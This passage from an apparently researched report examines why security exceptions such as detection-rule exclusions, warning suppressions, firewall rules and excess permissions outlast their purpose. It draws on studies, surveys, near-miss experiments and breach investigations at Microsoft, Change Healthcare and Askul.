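Sigma's maintainers receive reports from many organizations and can't easily find out whether anyone still uses the program that caused a false alarm. A company's own analysts can check, which should make it easier for them to remove an exclusion. But a company may have nobody assigned to maintain its rules, while Sigma's maintainers are active and their work is public. The survival rate inside a company could therefore be higher or lower than 86.7%. Companies rarely publish their detection rules because the rules show what their security teams can and cannot detect.

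Companies that use Sigma's rules also receive the exclusions in them. In the rule with 27 exclusions, a maintainer added a very broad one in October 2022, with a comment asking users to replace it with the specific programs they needed. It was unchanged three and a half years later. Any organization that installed the rule without reading the comment got an exception that its staff had never considered.

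A long-lived exclusion can still be correct. The exclusion from 2022 is as useful as ever if Defender's upgrades still delete and recreate their tasks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* can't determine which exclusions are wrong, because that depends on what each organization runs.

The study shows that many exclusions leave gaps. An attacker without special privileges could exploit 64.1% of the 5,336 excluded values that refer to file locations. The study found no evidence that anyone had done so, but it cites an experiment in which researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules in a real company network.

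The gaps also differ in seriousness. Of the same 5,336 values, 657 were broad and an attacker could use them without special privileges, so a review should start with those. Another 984 were narrow and would require special privileges to use, so reviewers could reasonably leave them alone. This ordering helps a small team more than an instruction to review everything, but the team would still need to check whether each broad exclusion is necessary on its own network.

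### Code warnings that no longer appear

Programmers make similar exceptions when they use static analyzers, tools that check code for likely mistakes without running it. A programmer who decides that a warning is wrong or not worth fixing can suppress it, often by adding a short comment next to the code. Unlike a detection rule, an analyzer can be rerun with the suppression switched off to see whether the warning would still appear, so obsolescence can be measured directly.

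An early study, *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), collected the warning suppressions in 1,425 Java projects that referred to one of two popular analyzers. False alarms were only a minor reason for suppressing warnings, and many suppressions postponed fixing real shortcomings in the code. The researchers couldn't tell how old the suppressions were because, to save space, they had copied the projects without their version histories. They also didn't measure how many had become unnecessary.

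In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 2,146 suppressions through the histories of ten Python projects. The suppressions that developers removed usually lasted no more than a few months, and the rest tended to stay for a long time. Some added in April 2015 were still there in August 2023. The study doesn't include a survival curve. More than 800 suppressions had been in the code for less than 309 days, but some of those were new, so the number doesn't show how many suppressions end within a year.

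Of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions of the ten projects, 952 (50.8%) were obsolete, meaning they suppressed nothing. For example, a developer might have renamed a badly named piece of code but left behind the comment that suppressed the warning about its name. About a tenth of the 952 were obsolete because the makers of the analyzer had renamed a warning and developers hadn't updated their comments, so the original problem could still have been in the code. Excluding these suppressions, the obsolete share would be about 48%.

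The share of obsolete suppressions also varied widely between projects. In one project, 136 of 138 suppressions did nothing, compared with three of 104 in another, which had removed many old suppressions when it switched to a different analyzer. The 50.8% average is therefore a poor guess for any particular project, and an organization would need to measure its own share.

Obsolete suppressions can also become harmful. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which a suppression came to hide more warnings, including six in which it had previously hidden none. One suppression that originally hid three warnings later hid 56 more, all hundreds of lines away from the comment. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person who made the later change was not the one who had added the suppression, and may never have known there was a warning.

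Developers often removed suppressions as a side effect of other work. Of 23 changes that removed at least one, nine had some other purpose, eight removed suppressions that had become useless, and five followed a fix to the underlying problem. In another case, developers deleted 199 files at once, which cut their project's suppressions from 530 to 230. This is what we would expect if, as explained earlier, exceptions last because removing them is burdensome.

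Security exceptions may get more attention than most suppressions of code warnings. In a wider sample of 46 Python projects, only 39 of 7,357 suppressions (about 0.5%) concerned security vulnerabilities. The largest group, 35.5%, concerned conventions such as naming and code style, where an obsolete suppression comment does little harm even if it stays in the code for years.

A suppression can also become obsolete without any change to the code. PVS-Studio, which makes a static analyzer, checked its own program and found that 324 of 744 suppression comments (44%) no longer did anything (*Comments that outlived errors*, 2026). The company credits improvements to its analyzer, which had stopped raising the false alarms. In Unreal Engine, a system for building video games, the share was 12% (270 of 2,215). PVS-Studio chose the projects itself and was promoting a new tool that deletes such comments,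 so these figures are weak evidence about the average project. Cobbs (2025), in *RFR*, a request for code review, proposed a Java compiler warning about suppressions that have no effect.

### Firewall rules without traffic

A firewall rule allows or blocks certain network traffic. Many began as requests to open a connection for one project, and the connection can stay open after the project ends. FireMon's *58% of Firewalls Fail High Severity Compliance Checks* (2026) reported that 69% of firewall rules were unused and 45% had no owner or documentation. FireMon sells software for managing firewall rules, and the figures come from its customers.

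A rule counts as unused if no traffic matched it during the measurement period, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This suggests that the rule is obsolete but doesn't prove it. A rule that lets staff connect to a backup data center may match no traffic until the main one fails. The firewall maker Palo Alto Networks notes in its instructions that an earlier rule in the list may already handle the traffic. In that case, the business still needs the connection even though the later rule does nothing. Unused rules also include some that nobody ever considered exceptions.

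The 69% figure doesn't seem very stable either. SC Magazine UK's *Many Enterprise Firewalls Fail Critical Compliance Checks* described an earlier FireMon report in which 30% of rules were inactive and more than 60% lacked an owner or documentation. A change in the customers, the measurement period or the definition seems more likely to explain the difference than companies more than doubling their share of unused rules while becoming much better at documenting them.

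Silenced alerts can't be the whole reason exceptions last if people also leave exceptions in place when evidence of disuse is easy to get. A firewall can count how often traffic matches each rule, so an administrator can look up which rules nobody uses, yet unused rules stay in place. One reason, according to Palo Alto Networks, is that the administrators who created them have left and nobody knows what the rules were for.

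Unneeded rules can be removed when someone investigates them. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) examined a real firewall that had 2,800 rules in 2013 and about 4,000 a year later. The researchers suspected that one rule did nothing, so they had the firewall record any traffic that matched it. After months without a match, they concluded that the administrator could remove it. This is good evidence for one rule, but checking all 4,000 as carefully would take a lot of work.

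### Permissions nobody needed

Programs that run in the cloud need permission to read files, change databases and use other services. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) compared the permissions granted to 789 publicly available applications on Amazon's cloud with the ones their code appeared to need. They found unneeded permissions in 47.7% of the applications. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55.

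More than half of the applications had no excess permissions, so a minority with very broad grants pulls that average up. Developers can use a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every permission of a certain kind, and a single wildcard for Amazon's file-storage service grants 106 permissions. In a more ordinary example from the study, a task-management application had five small programs that each needed one permission, but the developer had given all five the same six. Someone who took over the program that lists tasks could therefore also have deleted tasks.

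Some of those extra permissions were never needed, such as the task-listing program's permission to delete tasks. Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied the applications at one point in time, so they can't say how many permissions were too broad from the start, how many became unnecessary when the code changed, and how many became too broad when Amazon introduced more specific ones. A review at approval could catch the first kind, but an end date would be more useful for permissions that were once necessary.

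Companies can get part of the missing information from their own accounts. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) describes an Amazon tool that shows when someone last used a permission. The date of last use doesn't show how old a permission is, since one granted ten years ago may still be used every day. Companies could combine it with the date of the grant to see how long people keep permissions after they stop using them.

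The studies therefore answer different questions:

| Source | Exceptions or settings counted | Measures age? | Measures obsolescence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Exclusion Ratchet* | Exclusions in detection rules | Yes | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Suppressed Python warnings | Yes | Yes |
| Liargkovas and colleagues | Suppressed Java warnings | No | No |
| PVS-Studio | Suppression comments | No | Yes |
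| FireMon | Unused firewall rules | No | Only through disuse |
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta | Unneeded cloud permissions | No | No, only excess |

None of them reports how long an exception stays after its reason has gone, the number that would best show whether temporary exceptions outlive their purpose. For code warnings, a researcher could run the analyzer on each old version of a project, find the day a suppression stopped hiding anything, and start the survival curve from that day. Hu and colleagues already ran an analyzer on successive versions to find suppressions that hid new warnings, so they may have most of the data needed.

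## Experiments, interviews and surveys on seeking and granting exceptions

A version history shows when someone added an exception, but not their reasoning, and it leaves out people who broke the rule without asking. To learn about these decisions, researchers have interviewed staff, surveyed security leaders and given people hypothetical problems to solve.

### Asking permission or not

For *New Insights into the Justifiability of Organizational Information Security Policy Noncompliance* (2022), Soliman and Mohammadnazar interviewed 18 employees of a large Nordic university, from administrators to professors, between 2016 and 2018. They showed each person the university's security policy and discussed which rules the person broke and why.

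Fourteen of the 18 said that learning the policy was not their responsibility. Many had never seen it or couldn't remember it, and people can't request an exception to a rule they don't know about. Thirteen criticized the policy itself, and 13 said their violations did no harm. Half said they had to break the rules to get their work done, which is close to one of the University of Texas at Austin's grounds for granting exceptions. These employees could have made that argument to the security office beforehand.

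Many of the violations were too small to request an exception for, though. Much of the discussion concerned a rule against any personal use of work computers, and nobody is likely to file a request before looking at a holiday website at lunch. Soliman and Mohammadnazar reasonably suggest that the university may need to change a rule like this instead of correcting its staff. The interviews also can't show whether a justification led to a violation, because people may have thought of the justification only when the researcher asked.

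Eight people said they followed their own rules, which they trusted because nothing had gone wrong so far. One said of this habit, "I think it has been quite successful thus far." A reviewer who renews an exception because there have been no incidents is reasoning the same way.

*A Study on Response to Users' Inhibitory Factors in Exceptional Rules* (Murasaki, Inaba and Harada, 2018) is a Japanese literature review on formal exceptions that grew out of one researcher's experience of approving them. Requests were often urgent, but approval took time and effort, especially when a superior also had to sign. The review describes three obstacles: some staff don't know that an exception procedure exists, some misunderstand it, and others understand it but ignore it. Murasaki and colleagues collected no new data, so they can't say how common each obstacle is.

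They recommend training for staff who don't know or understand the procedure. But they also cite a study of behavior that can leak information, which found that ignorance of the rules mattered much less than a workplace culture that tolerated misconduct. If the same is true of exceptions, training will have a limited effect. The 14 university employees who said that explaining the policy was someone else's job may have been making an excuse as much as identifying a cause.

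For staff who knowingly avoid the procedure, Murasaki and colleagues suggest penalties and faster approval. A hypothetical example shows how approval time affects the penalty needed. If waiting costs a team $2,000 a day and approval takes 15 days, asking costs $30,000. If a team that doesn't ask has a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be equivalent to more than $600,000 for asking to be cheaper. With one-day approval, that threshold would fall to $40,000. At the State Department's 2018 average of 416 workdays, it would exceed $16 million.

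To speed up approval, Murasaki and colleagues propose several levels of exception. An organization would decide in advance what skills, experience, qualifications and authority each level requires, so the approver could quickly check whether an applicant qualifies. The weakness of relying on experience is that, according to the same review, experienced staff are the people who skip steps because they know the rules so well. Fast approval would at least record their exceptions, but the approver would still need to consider the risk as well as the applicant.

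### When the approver is on holiday

Antoniou's doctoral dissertation, *Designing an effective information security policy for exceptional situations in an organization* (2015), used a story about an exception procedure that fails when someone needs it. Jack works for a software company and needs access to some files to meet an important customer's deadline. The company forbids staff to share passwords, and only the senior security specialist, who is on holiday, can approve an exception. Matt, who works for the specialist, could give Jack access, but only by breaking the policy. If he refuses, the company will miss the deadline and have to compensate the customer.

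Antoniou wanted to test policies that tell staff when they may break a rule. One would let an employee break a rule if doing so would do the company more good than following it. Another would allow it if more of the people involved would benefit. A third would have the employee consider whether the company's president would let any responsible employee do the same.

All 32 participants worked for Antoniou's employer, and he did not assign them to the two groups at random. They rated 18 statements on matters such as whether it is acceptable to violate the policy when in a hurry. Antoniou reports that the results supported all three of his hypotheses, but his statistical tests could not have shown this.

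His main test, which was supposed to compare the two groups' answers, gives an average difference of −7.000 and a standard deviation of 4.711. Subtracting the participant numbers (1 to 16 in each group) from the group codes (1 and 2) gives exactly the same figures. The test therefore compared two sets of labels instead of the answers. The other three tests checked only whether a total score differed from zero, but each total covered six statements scored from 1 to 5, so it was always at least six. These three tests were also supposed to cover different statements, yet their results are identical to the last decimal place.

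The dissertation therefore gives no evidence that such policies work. They could also make exceptions harder to end. If Matt can decide for himself, there may be no written request, end date or entry in the exception register. The company could solve Jack's problem more simply by naming a deputy who can approve exceptions while the specialist is away.

### What 200 security leaders reported

In January 2026, the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 200 US cybersecurity leaders for Replica Cyber, which sells secure computing environments for sensitive work. According to Replica Cyber's *Trading Safety for Speed* (2026), all 200 organizations had granted a security or compliance exception in the previous year to keep high-risk digital work moving. Of these, 63% used a formal, documented process, and 33.5% approved exceptions informally by email, chat or word of mouth. Barracuda's summary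 of the survey, *Security exceptions are increasing cybersecurity risk, survey finds*, differs from the original report in giving the informal share as 36%.

The 100% figure is less surprising than it sounds because every organization had at least 2,000 employees and did work that could seriously harm it if something went wrong, such as company takeovers or experiments with AI. An organization also needed to grant only one exception in a year to count, so the figure doesn't show whether it granted one or thousands.

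The informal approvals are more worrying. Replica Cyber says they had limited controls and documentation, so later reviewers may never learn about some of them. But the survey didn't count individual exceptions, so we can't conclude that a third of all exceptions were informal.

Barracuda, a security company, writes that the survey clearly shows that far too many exceptions are permanent, but the published figures don't measure how long any exception lasted or how many became permanent. Barracuda gives the example of a marketing team that gets permission to use a risky AI tool. By the time the security staff find a safer one, the team has built complex workflows around the first and gets another exception. This is a plausible case of exceptions lasting because other work depends on them, but it is not a survey result.

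The survey also asked what had happened when no approved environment was available for high-risk work. Among chief information security officers, 59% said that teams had gone ahead on ordinary corporate systems despite reservations, compared with 21% of vice presidents of cybersecurity. Replica Cyber takes this as a sign of the business pressure on security chiefs. But the question was about what had happened in the organization, not what the respondent had allowed, so the chiefs may have heard about more cases. The groups may also have been small, since the percentages are possible with only 29 chiefs and 19 vice presidents.

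Replica Cyber concludes that organizations need infrastructure that makes exceptions unnecessary, rather than better documentation. That may be right for some kinds of work, but the company sells such infrastructure, and the survey did not compare organizations that had it with those that didn't.

### How people judge a lucky escape

According to Vaughan's theory of normalization, a year without a disaster makes people accept more risk. Surveys and interviews can't easily show whether this is true, but experimenters can test parts of it by telling some people about a lucky escape and comparing their choices with those of people who weren't told.

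Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They argue that people judge such events as successes and so feel safer, which prevents them from learning. In one experiment, everyone received the same data on failures, but only one group also read about near misses. In another task, they had students enter a mission's daily operations, with estimates of possible wheel damage, and paid them according to their results. In the experiments, people took more risks after near misses.

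Dillon and Tinsley also distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Someone renewing the exception for the finance team's password-only login might write the same 1% chance of a break-in as last year and still feel safer. If so, requiring a probability on the renewal form wouldn't by itself prevent the effect.

A related effect is outcome bias, in which people rate a decision more favorably when it turns out well than when the same decision turns out badly. The original 1988 experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, published their plan in advance, repeated the experiment online with 692 people, and found the same bias. FORRT's online catalogue of replications, in the entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, also lists the replication as successful. This supports the idea that an approver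 gets too much credit for an exception that happened to cause no trouble, but it doesn't show that the approver will take a bigger risk next time.

A near miss can also make people more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people made riskier decisions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Suppose the finance tool's login records show that someone tried 4,000 passwords and failed. One reviewer may conclude that the password is strong, and another that an attacker has found the tool.

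Some people may find near misses more reassuring than others do. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures this tendency. Respondents' scores helped predict how they reacted to a near miss in an invented disaster. Two reviewers who agree on all the facts in the same login records could therefore reach opposite decisions.

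### Near misses in computer security

The simple version of the theory did worse for decisions about computer security. Rosoff, Cui and John (2013), in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, varied whether people had a previous near miss and whether the choices were worded as gains or losses. For example, an experimenter can describe the same result as saving 80 of 100 files or losing 20. People who had a near miss were significantly more likely to choose the safer option when the choices were worded as gains.

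This doesn't refute the earlier experiments, because participants may have seen the near miss more as a warning than as a success. But a security team can't assume that every near miss will make people careless, and it might be able to use one as a warning if somebody notices it. The participants knew about their near miss, while reviewers of an exception often won't know about one, so these experiments don't test whether the absence of any known incident also reassures people.

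Another experiment found no sign that near misses made people careless when they knew the odds and had real money at stake. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) had 160 people trade insurance against a loss on an 18-field wheel. One field cost an uninsured player about €14 if that round was chosen for payment, and stopping on either neighboring field counted as a near miss. Near misses had no significant effect on how individuals valued the insurance. When people traded with one another in a market, buyers became more cautious after a near miss and offered about 0.26 units more for insurance. Bids averaged roughly 2.2 units across the whole experiment.

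Heinrich and colleagues say this appears to contradict Dillon and Tinsley, but they note that the earlier studies used hypothetical scenarios and did not involve a market. This overstates the difference over money, since Dillon and Tinsley paid students by results in at least one task. A more important difference is that everyone at the wheel knew the chance of a loss was exactly 1 in 18 on every spin, so a near miss gave them no new information about the odds. People who review exceptions don't know the odds, so they can much more easily talk themselves into a lower estimate. The result for individuals is also weak evidence that near misses have no effect, because only 32 people valued the insurance without seeing anyone else's choices, and participants saw only about two near misses each.

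The direction of a near miss can affect how cautious people become. In a separate betting experiment that Heinrich and colleagues describe, people became more cautious when a wheel stopped just before the losing field and less cautious when it stopped just after.

The experiments test different steps of the argument, as this table shows:

| Step in the argument | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A good outcome makes a decision look better | Aiyer and colleagues | Supported |
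| A near miss leads people to take more risk | Dillon and Tinsley | Supported |
| The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss | Tinsley and colleagues | Supported |
| A near miss leads to more risk in computer security | Rosoff, Cui and John | More caution with gain wording |
| A near miss leads to more risk when the odds are known | Heinrich and colleagues | No significant effect individually, more caution in a market |
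| A group gradually lowers its own standard | None of these | Not tested |

None of these studies directly repeats Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. The last step is untested, and it matters most for a standing exception. To test it, experimenters would have to have a committee set a limit, see the results and set the limit again, over many rounds.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is closer to real decisions but harder to interpret. Heinrich and colleagues cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more likely to let their insurance lapse, but those people may have differed from their neighbors in other ways. According to a study reported by Design World, people at NASA recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, though such leaders may also run better projects in general. A security chief might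 get a similar benefit by asking people to report near misses at every exception renewal.

### Testing an end date

The interviews give people's reasons in detail, but they come from one university. The survey covers 200 organizations, but it relies on what one leader in each could remember and was willing to report. The near-miss experiments can show cause and effect, but the participants had no colleague waiting for an answer and no system that might fail if they said no.

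None of these studies randomly varied an exception's end date in a working organization. A security office could do this by randomly giving half of its new low-risk exceptions a 90-day limit and the other half a six-month limit. After 18 months, someone would inspect the systems themselves to see which exceptions were still in effect, and ask an outside engineer which were still needed. If the shorter limit only produced more renewals, the two groups would look much the same, and the office would have added paperwork with no benefit.

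If half of the exceptions in the one-year group were still in effect after 18 months, the trial would need about 170 exceptions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 35%. An organization that grants ten a month would take almost three years to collect enough for both groups, so several organizations would probably have to run the trial together.

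## Breaches in which a control had been suspended or never applied

A trial of end dates could show only whether exceptions end sooner. The best evidence that lasting exceptions do harm comes from breach investigations, where investigators trace an attack back to the weaknesses that made it possible. One of the most detailed covers the 2023 theft of US officials' email from Microsoft.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an inquiry by a US panel of government and private-sector experts, concluded that Microsoft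 could have prevented the intrusion.

### An old key that still worked

When someone logs in to an online mail service, an identity system checks who they are and issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies them. It signs the token with a secret key, and the mail server checks that signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens in other people's names without logging in, so neither a password nor a second login factor stops them.

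Companies regularly replace ("rotate") their signing keys because they may not notice a theft. The identity system starts signing with a new key, and the mail server later stops accepting the old one, which makes any stolen copy useless. The Board suggests replacing keys often, for example every month. Someone who steals a key at a random point in a monthly cycle has about two weeks, on average, to use it.

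The hackers used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. When the attack began 26 months after that date, Microsoft's systems still accepted signatures made with the key. It was comparable to a security exception that remains in effect after its expiry date.

### Why Microsoft stopped replacing keys

Microsoft's identity system for consumer accounts was more than 20 years old, and staff replaced its keys infrequently and by hand. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, the company stopped replacing them altogether. It had automated the process for business accounts and meant to do the same for consumer accounts, but hadn't done so by 2023.

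Key replacement can cause outages. If engineers remove a key that a service still relies on, the service rejects valid tokens and its users can't get in. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why Teams, Xbox Live, and Office 365 went down* describes such a failure in March 2021. An automated system was removing old keys on a schedule, and Microsoft had marked one key to be kept longer than normal during a complex migration. This exception to the schedule exposed a bug and so contributed to the outage. It may not be the outage that led to the pause, because the Board links that one to manual replacement.

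Stopping a process that has just caused a major outage is sensible if someone then repairs and restarts it. The obvious way for Microsoft to end the pause was to finish the automation, but it didn't make that a priority. It also had no automated alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were. Neglect and fear of causing another outage, two of the earlier explanations for why exceptions last, could account for the delay.

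The pause was deliberate, since the Board criticizes it as a decision. But the Board doesn't say who made the decision, how long the pause was supposed to last, or whether anyone signed a risk acceptance. The pause might have been a properly approved exception, or an instruction an engineering manager gave during the outage that nobody revisited.

### What else the attack needed

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but doesn't know how the hackers stole the key. In September 2023, the company wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realized it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

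A consumer key should also have worked only for consumer mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one place, but it hadn't adequately updated the software that was supposed to distinguish them. Its business mail service therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that without this flaw, the attack would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other business customer.

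Microsoft also had no check that would have caught the forged tokens. Google had redesigned its identity system to record as many tokens as possible in a database when it issues them, so that it can recognize a token it never issued. Security analysts at the State Department were the first to notice the attack on Microsoft, because they had paid for extra logs and written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes.

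The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys manually, finished automating the process and set up alerts for old keys. It did not make clear whether any one of these measures would have been enough. An alert alone would not have been, because someone would still have had to act on it. The case for manual replacement assumes that Microsoft would have retired the key in March 2021 as planned, since the key had already been in use for about five years when manual replacement was paused.

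The pause in key replacement left this key usable, but ending the pause might not have kept the hackers out. The same group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, and Microsoft suspects a connection but has no direct evidence of one. If the hackers stole the key then, regular replacement would have made it worthless long before 2023. If they stole it in early 2023, they might have been able to take a current key instead.

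### What Microsoft has changed

In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it had moved the signing keys for consumer and business accounts into hardware security modules, which are designed to keep keys from being copied, and was replacing the keys automatically. It has since moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which protect data even while a program is using it.

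The work was part of a larger security program with 28 objectives. SecurityWeek reported that, according to Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, five were near completion and 11 had made significant progress by April 2025. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*, which summarizes a November 2025 progress report, still describes the protection of signing keys as "significant progress" rather than finished. By that November, the company had moved about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts.

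If Microsoft's own progress figures are accurate, staff no longer have to replace the keys by hand, which removes the original reason for the pause. But automation can fail too, as it did in March 2021, and engineers might then have good reason to pause key replacement again.

### Change Healthcare's missing second factor

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handles insurance claims and payments for much of the US health system. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told senators in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024) that criminals had used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal on 12 February 2024. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough. Nine days later, the criminals launched ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment, and Witty decided to pay the ransom.

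The attack stopped some services for more than two months and put the data of one in three Americans at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. Change had other weaknesses besides the missing second factor. The attackers then took over the server that managed accounts across the network, and the ransomware reached Change's backup systems.

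Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reported that UnitedHealth required multi-factor login company-wide and that Change's own experts had publicly recommended it in 2022. Witty testified that the company was still trying to understand why the server lacked it, according to MPR News' *Change Healthcare cyberattack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication* (2024).

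The Senate Finance Committee then asked the company in writing whether the server had violated the policy or the policy had allowed older servers to go without a second factor. UnitedHealth Group did not say which in its *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*. It replied that its policies required multi-factor login on external-facing applications, that it had bought Change in late 2022, and that a team had been working to bring this older server up to standard.

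Witty complicated this answer on the same day as the Senate hearing, when he told a House committee that some older technologies might have other security controls "as a compensatory factor." In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2024), its chairman, Ron Wyden, took this to mean that UnitedHealth had apparently decided to waive its policy for servers running older software. That is possible, but Witty was describing what might happen in certain situations and didn't say that anyone had approved a compensating control for this server.

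The public record therefore shows that a known rule was not applied everywhere, but it shows no approved exception. The company may have planned to upgrade Change's systems without knowing about this portal, or it may have known about the portal and left it running until the upgrade. If it knew, the server was in effect an exception for more than a year, whether or not anyone recorded it as one. In October 2024, Wyden (2024) was still asking whether auditors had reviewed the server before the attack, and requested five years of audit reports.

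### An old test account at Microsoft

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected hackers linked to Russian intelligence in its corporate email. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) explains that the group started with password spraying, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. To avoid notice, the hackers tried only a small number of accounts and made few attempts on each. One password worked on an old test account that didn't have multi-factor login.

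The hackers got from a test account to executives' mail through an old test application that still had privileged access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They used it to give their own applications permission to read mailboxes. Requiring a second authentication factor on the account would probably have stopped them from getting in this way. Removing the application's unnecessary access would have kept them from reaching corporate email through the test account.

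Microsoft wrote that if the same team set up the test environment today, mandatory policy would ensure that it had multi-factor login. This suggests that the account was older than the rule, or at least than its enforcement, and that nobody later applied the rule to it. Microsoft mentions no exception, so the case looks most like an oversight. An exception register would have helped only if someone had first found the account and added it.

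### An account left out "exceptionally"

Askul, a Japanese company that sells office supplies, referred more clearly to an exception in its December 2025 report on a ransomware attack. The attack began on 5 June and stayed hidden until the attackers encrypted Askul's servers on 19 October. *アスクル株式会社のランサムウェア攻撃被害報告書を読み解く* (2025), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, quotes Askul's finding that the attackers got in by misusing the password of a contractor's administrator account, to which Askul had "exceptionally" (例外的に) not applied multi-factor login.

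The attackers stole about 590,000 records of business customers and 132,000 of consumers, according to SecurityWeek. Askul (2026) reports that shipments stopped for about two months, although the company had started a trial of limited shipping by the end of October.

Of these cases, Askul's comes closest to naming an exception as a cause. But the Japanese word can mean either an approved exception or just an account treated differently from the rest. The quoted finding doesn't include who made the decision, why, or for how long. It also comes from the company's own report, whereas the Board was investigating someone else's mistakes.

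The attackers got in through the contractor's account, but other weaknesses made the attack worse. Askul had no round-the-clock monitoring, which gave the attackers a better chance of staying hidden for 136 days. In the ransomware cases that Trend Micro helped with between 2019 and 2024, the time from break-in to encryption averaged about seven days. Askul also kept backups in the same data center as its logistics systems, and the attackers encrypted the backups too.

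| Breach | Missing control | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Regular key replacement | Deliberate pause, with no published approval or end date |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Multi-factor login | Gap in a known rule, with no answer on whether anyone approved it |
| Microsoft corporate email, disclosed January 2024 | Multi-factor login | Probable oversight involving an old account |
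| Askul, 2025 | Multi-factor login | Described as exceptional, with no published approver, reason or end date |

### Why breach reports can't give the risk

These cases show that a missing control can contribute to serious harm, but not how often it does. Investigators study breaches, as they did the Challenger and Columbia accidents, because something went wrong. They don't study an exception that lasted six years without causing trouble, such as an exploitable exclusion in a detection rule that no attacker ever found.

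Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 companies each have one remote-access portal, and that 500 of the portals lack a second authentication factor. In a year, attackers break into 10 of those 500 and 19 of the other 9,500. The risk is 2% without a second factor and 0.2% with one, a tenfold difference.

Someone who reads only the 29 breach reports will find that 10 of the portals, or 34%, lacked a second factor. If 34% of all 10,000 portals also lacked one, the missing control would make no difference to the risk. The reader can't rule this out, because the reports leave out the 9,971 companies with no breach. Even with the tenfold increase in risk, 490 of the 500 portals without a second factor would go the year without a breach, and their owners might conclude that the exception was harmless.

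A cyber insurer could make the comparison, because it also knows about clients that had no breach. It would need to record each client's exceptions before any attack, since investigators look much harder for missing controls afterward. It would also have to allow for the possibility that companies with many exceptions are less careful in other ways.

Breach reports are also a poor source on how exceptions are managed, because companies have legal reasons to keep the details private. A signed exception would help show that the company knew about the weakness, and an expired one would help show that it had also ignored its own deadline. When the Cyber Safety Review Board asked Microsoft about correcting its explanation of the stolen key, the company replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged legal advice. UnitedHealth answered the senators' question about its policy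 while Wyden was pressing for more information, and within weeks he asked two federal agencies to investigate the company. A company under that kind of pressure has little reason to volunteer who approved an exception, or to admit that nobody did.

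## Ways of making exceptions end and how well they work

In all four of those breaches, the missing control would have stayed missing until someone restored it. The most direct way to make exceptions end is to reverse this, so that an exception stops working on its end date unless someone renews it.

### Access that ends by itself

Hazelhurst (2001), in *A Proposal for Dynamic Access Lists for TCP/IP Packet Filering*, designed a firewall that would work this way. His example is a user who needs a certain connection for 15 minutes a day, or about 1% of the time. An ordinary firewall rule would leave that connection open all the time.

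Under his design, the user's computer sends the firewall a request that identifies the user, lists the connections wanted and gives an expiry time. The administrator has already marked each blocking rule with the groups of users who may override it. For example, staff might be able to open connections to staff machines, and students to student machines. An unmarked rule allows no exceptions. The firewall replies that it can grant all, some or none of the request. If the user confirms in time, the firewall opens the connection and records the time. It periodically checks its exceptions and deletes any that have expired.

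At Illinois State University, an expired exemption produces a ticket and an email, and someone still has to change the system. Hazelhurst's firewall would make the change automatically, so an exception could remain in place after its end date only until the next check. If exceptions last mainly because people neglect them, this should solve most of the problem, since nobody would have to find the owner or remember the reason.

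The proposal would do much less about standing exceptions, because the user chooses the expiry time, with no maximum, and can renew by sending a single message with a new one. Hazelhurst also expected the "user" to be, in most cases, a program acting for a person, and a program could renew the same exception for years without anyone thinking about it. He considered having the firewall delete exceptions that carried no traffic, which would have removed some obsolete ones, but thought this would be considerably more complex. The experiments he proposed were about speed, with a target of five seconds to grant a request, and would not have shown whether people let their exceptions expire.

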